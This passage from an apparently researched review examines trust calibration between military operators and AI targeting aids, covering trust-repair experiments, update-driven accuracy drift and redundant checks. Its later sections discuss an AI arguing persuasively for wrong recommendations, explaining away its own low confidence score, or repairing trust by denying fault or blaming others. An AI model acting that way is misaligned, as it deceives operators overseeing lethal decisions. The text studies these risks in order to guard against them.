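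The method also assumes immediate and accurate feedback, as Henrique and Santos acknowledge. A military aid would rarely receive feedback on whether a cancelled strike would have been correct. It could train on exercises with known targets, but that training might not carry over to the next battle.

A more basic limit is that the system may lack information the operator has, such as the scout's radio report. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that assign each decision to either a person or an AI. Such a system has to identify the cases in which each is better. This becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. An aid that has no access to the scout's report could advise the operator to trust the drone when the operator knows better.

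*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) proposes a model in which the system's autonomy changes with the mission and joint decisions take account of how confident the person and the machine are. So far the evidence comes from modeling and simulation. Any such scheme could favor an overconfident machine. For example, a drone might report 95 percent confidence that an object under trees is a tank, when it is right only 60 percent of the time in those conditions. The scheme may then choose the drone's answer over that of an operator who is 80 percent sure the object is a tractor, and who is right 80 percent of the time at that level of confidence.

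### Trust over time and its repair

Calibration methods usually deal with one decision at a time, but operators remember how a system has behaved. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) propose that a person and a robot build up "relationship equity", a running balance of good and bad experiences. A team with a high balance can maintain trust after a mistake, while even a small mistake may damage trust in a team with a low balance.

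De Visser and colleagues' theory has the robot predict when its behavior will fall short of what its partner expects. If it predicts a shortfall, it uses trust dampening, which means lowering expectations in advance, for example by warning of its limits or asking for help. If it fails unexpectedly, it tries to repair trust afterwards. The researchers present their claims as propositions for others to test and deliberately leave open how to measure trust.

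Dampening, or lowering an operator's excessive trust, is limited because a robot that is confident and wrong would give no warning. Goodwill from years of good experience may also lead an operator to excuse the first few errors after an enemy changes its camouflage, which can hide a drop in the system's performance. The proposed methods for repairing trust include denying fault, blaming someone else and insisting that no error occurred, which might restore trust without making the system any more reliable.

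Experiments on trust repair raise the same concern. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students followed a human or robot guide on two simulated scouting missions. On each mission an explosive went off nearby. The guide attributed one explosion to its sensor being too weak to detect the device, and the other to its decision to take the quickest route. The students rated their guide from 1 to 5.

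| Rating | After the explosion | After "weak sensor" | After the explosion | After "quickest route" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting the error raised all three ratings. But a guide whose sensor is too weak to detect explosives will probably miss the next one too, so the students had little reason to think it was more able. The fall in benevolence ratings after the other explanation makes more sense, because the students had learned that the guide would risk their safety to save time. Human and robot guides restored trust equally well.

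In the house-search study, civilians regained more trust when the drone apologized and explained its mistake. The apology had no clear effect on the military group, some of whom told the researchers that soldiers say "I was wrong" but rarely "I am sorry". Because the researchers analyzed the groups separately, a significant result in only one doesn't establish that the groups differ, though there may be a real cultural difference. *Towards Ethical AI* describes a separate experiment in which neither apologies nor denials effectively restored trust after an autonomous teammate behaved unethically.

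The best way to restore an operator's trust after a fault is to show evidence that engineers have found and fixed it. F-16 pilots seem to have kept using their collision-avoidance system partly because they could predict when a known fault would recur.

### Updates and new terrain

The trust an operator builds through experience applies to a particular version of the software in a particular place. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 papers on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) describe AI systems as "brittle" because they can struggle with tasks only slightly different from those they were designed for. An update can change a system's accuracy without changing anything on the operator's screen.

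Operators may take a long time to notice that an update has made a system less accurate. Suppose an update lowers accuracy in woodland from 95 to 80 percent, and the operator learns whether ten of the system's recommendations there were correct. There is a 38 percent chance that the operator will see no more than one error, which would look normal for the old version. In combat, the operator may learn only a few of the results, and late.

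Retesting every version would be safer but would require many test cases. Testers need about 150 cases in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 2 percent. If the system is updated every month and tested in ten kinds of terrain, they need 1,500 cases a month, and a single error would increase that number. If the tests are not finished, commanders could require operators to confirm every strike in the untested terrain.

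Software can also measure how familiar a scene is. The AI in the skin-lesion study gave a reliability score based on how closely its internal processing of a picture resembled its processing of training pictures. One prediction had a cancer score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11. A similar score could warn a drone's operator of unfamiliar terrain. However, the AI might mistake a decoy for an ordinary tank and still give a high reliability score, because the picture would look familiar.

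### When the system argues well

None of these experiments tested a calibration method against a system that argues persuasively for its mistakes. Test results have an advantage against such a system because they come from testers and can reach operators before the system presents its argument. But accuracy figures don't show how often operators accept the system's wrong recommendations after reading its reasons, so testers should measure that too.

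A confidence score could help keep operators from trusting a system too much if separate software calculated it and the operator saw it before the system's output. Otherwise, a language model might explain away its own low score. Errors planted to test officers should come with good arguments, or officers may learn to catch only the poorly argued ones.

Making operators decide before they see the AI's advice would preserve a record of their initial judgment. They might still change their minds, as about half of the cadets in the war dilemma did, but a second officer could compare the two answers and ask what new evidence justified the change. The contextual bandit doesn't take arguments as input, so persuasive wording can't affect it directly. However, its inputs include the team's opinion after the person has considered the AI's advice, so persuasion could still influence it unless designers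 removed that input.

A second AI system could check the first if it made different mistakes. Suppose two programs classify vehicles as tanks or non-tanks, and each is wrong about 10 percent of them. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1 percent of vehicles, and when they agree they will be wrong 1.2 percent of the time. If half of each program's errors are shared, perhaps because both learned from the same pictures, they will be wrong 5.6 percent of the time when they agree. The second program should also receive the raw data instead of the first program's argument, which might mislead it too.

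A second sensor of a different kind is less likely to fail for the same reasons as the first. A heat sensor could reveal that a supposed tank has a cold engine, even if the software has identified it as a tank by its shape. The enemy could put a heater in a decoy, but would then have to fool both sensors. The second sensor can check physical facts, but it can't determine whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to the people in the next house.

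### The case against calibration as the aim

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply trust calibration to decisions it doesn't fit. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The tool was right about the distance, but the hiker also needed to consider shelter and whether to wait or turn back.

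One critique of trust calibration distinguishes small worlds from large ones. In a small world, a decision maker can list the options, the possible events and their consequences. In a large world, some of these are unknown and perhaps unknowable. Calibration requires a correct answer to judge the AI against, but many large-world decisions have none. It also assumes that people's goals stay fixed, although an AI can change what its users believe or want.

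Benk and Sokol add that deciding whether to trust an AI is only one way of handling uncertainty. People can also follow a rule or proceed in small steps, and they may first need to work out their goals and options.

The argument applies to many military decisions. A drone might correctly identify a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. Even if the operator's trust in the identification were perfectly calibrated, the strike could still be wrong. In Minab, commanders also had to decide whether to strike from old records or check them first.

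Defenders of calibration can reply that much of what military systems do belongs to small worlds, where questions have definite answers, such as whether an aircraft will hit the ground or whether a radar contact is a missile. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for such problems. Larger decisions also depend on these answers, because a commander who misjudges how often the software mistakes tractors for tanks will choose badly however carefully the goals were set.

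The hiker's accident could be a failure of calibration, because trust concerns a particular task. A tool that measures distance deserves trust about distance but not about safety in a storm. An operator who takes "this is a tank" to mean "this is a target to strike" makes the same mistake. Benk and Sokol could answer that a person must understand the whole decision to notice what the tool leaves out, and that trust scores do not measure this understanding.

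Benk and Sokol also argue that better mathematics alone is not enough for calibration. A 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues judges reliance against an ideal decision maker who knows the value of every outcome, but Benk and Sokol object that this works only once someone has defined the problem. The override rule has the same limit, because someone has to decide how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target before anyone can calculate when to cancel.

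Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by how well its structure represented the person's goals and whether the strategy was appropriate. They concede that people tend to judge by results, and that calling the hiker's choice successful may seem absurd to most. An army would also find a sound process harder to test than accuracy, and a supplier could claim that its software follows a sound process even if it often misidentifies vehicles.
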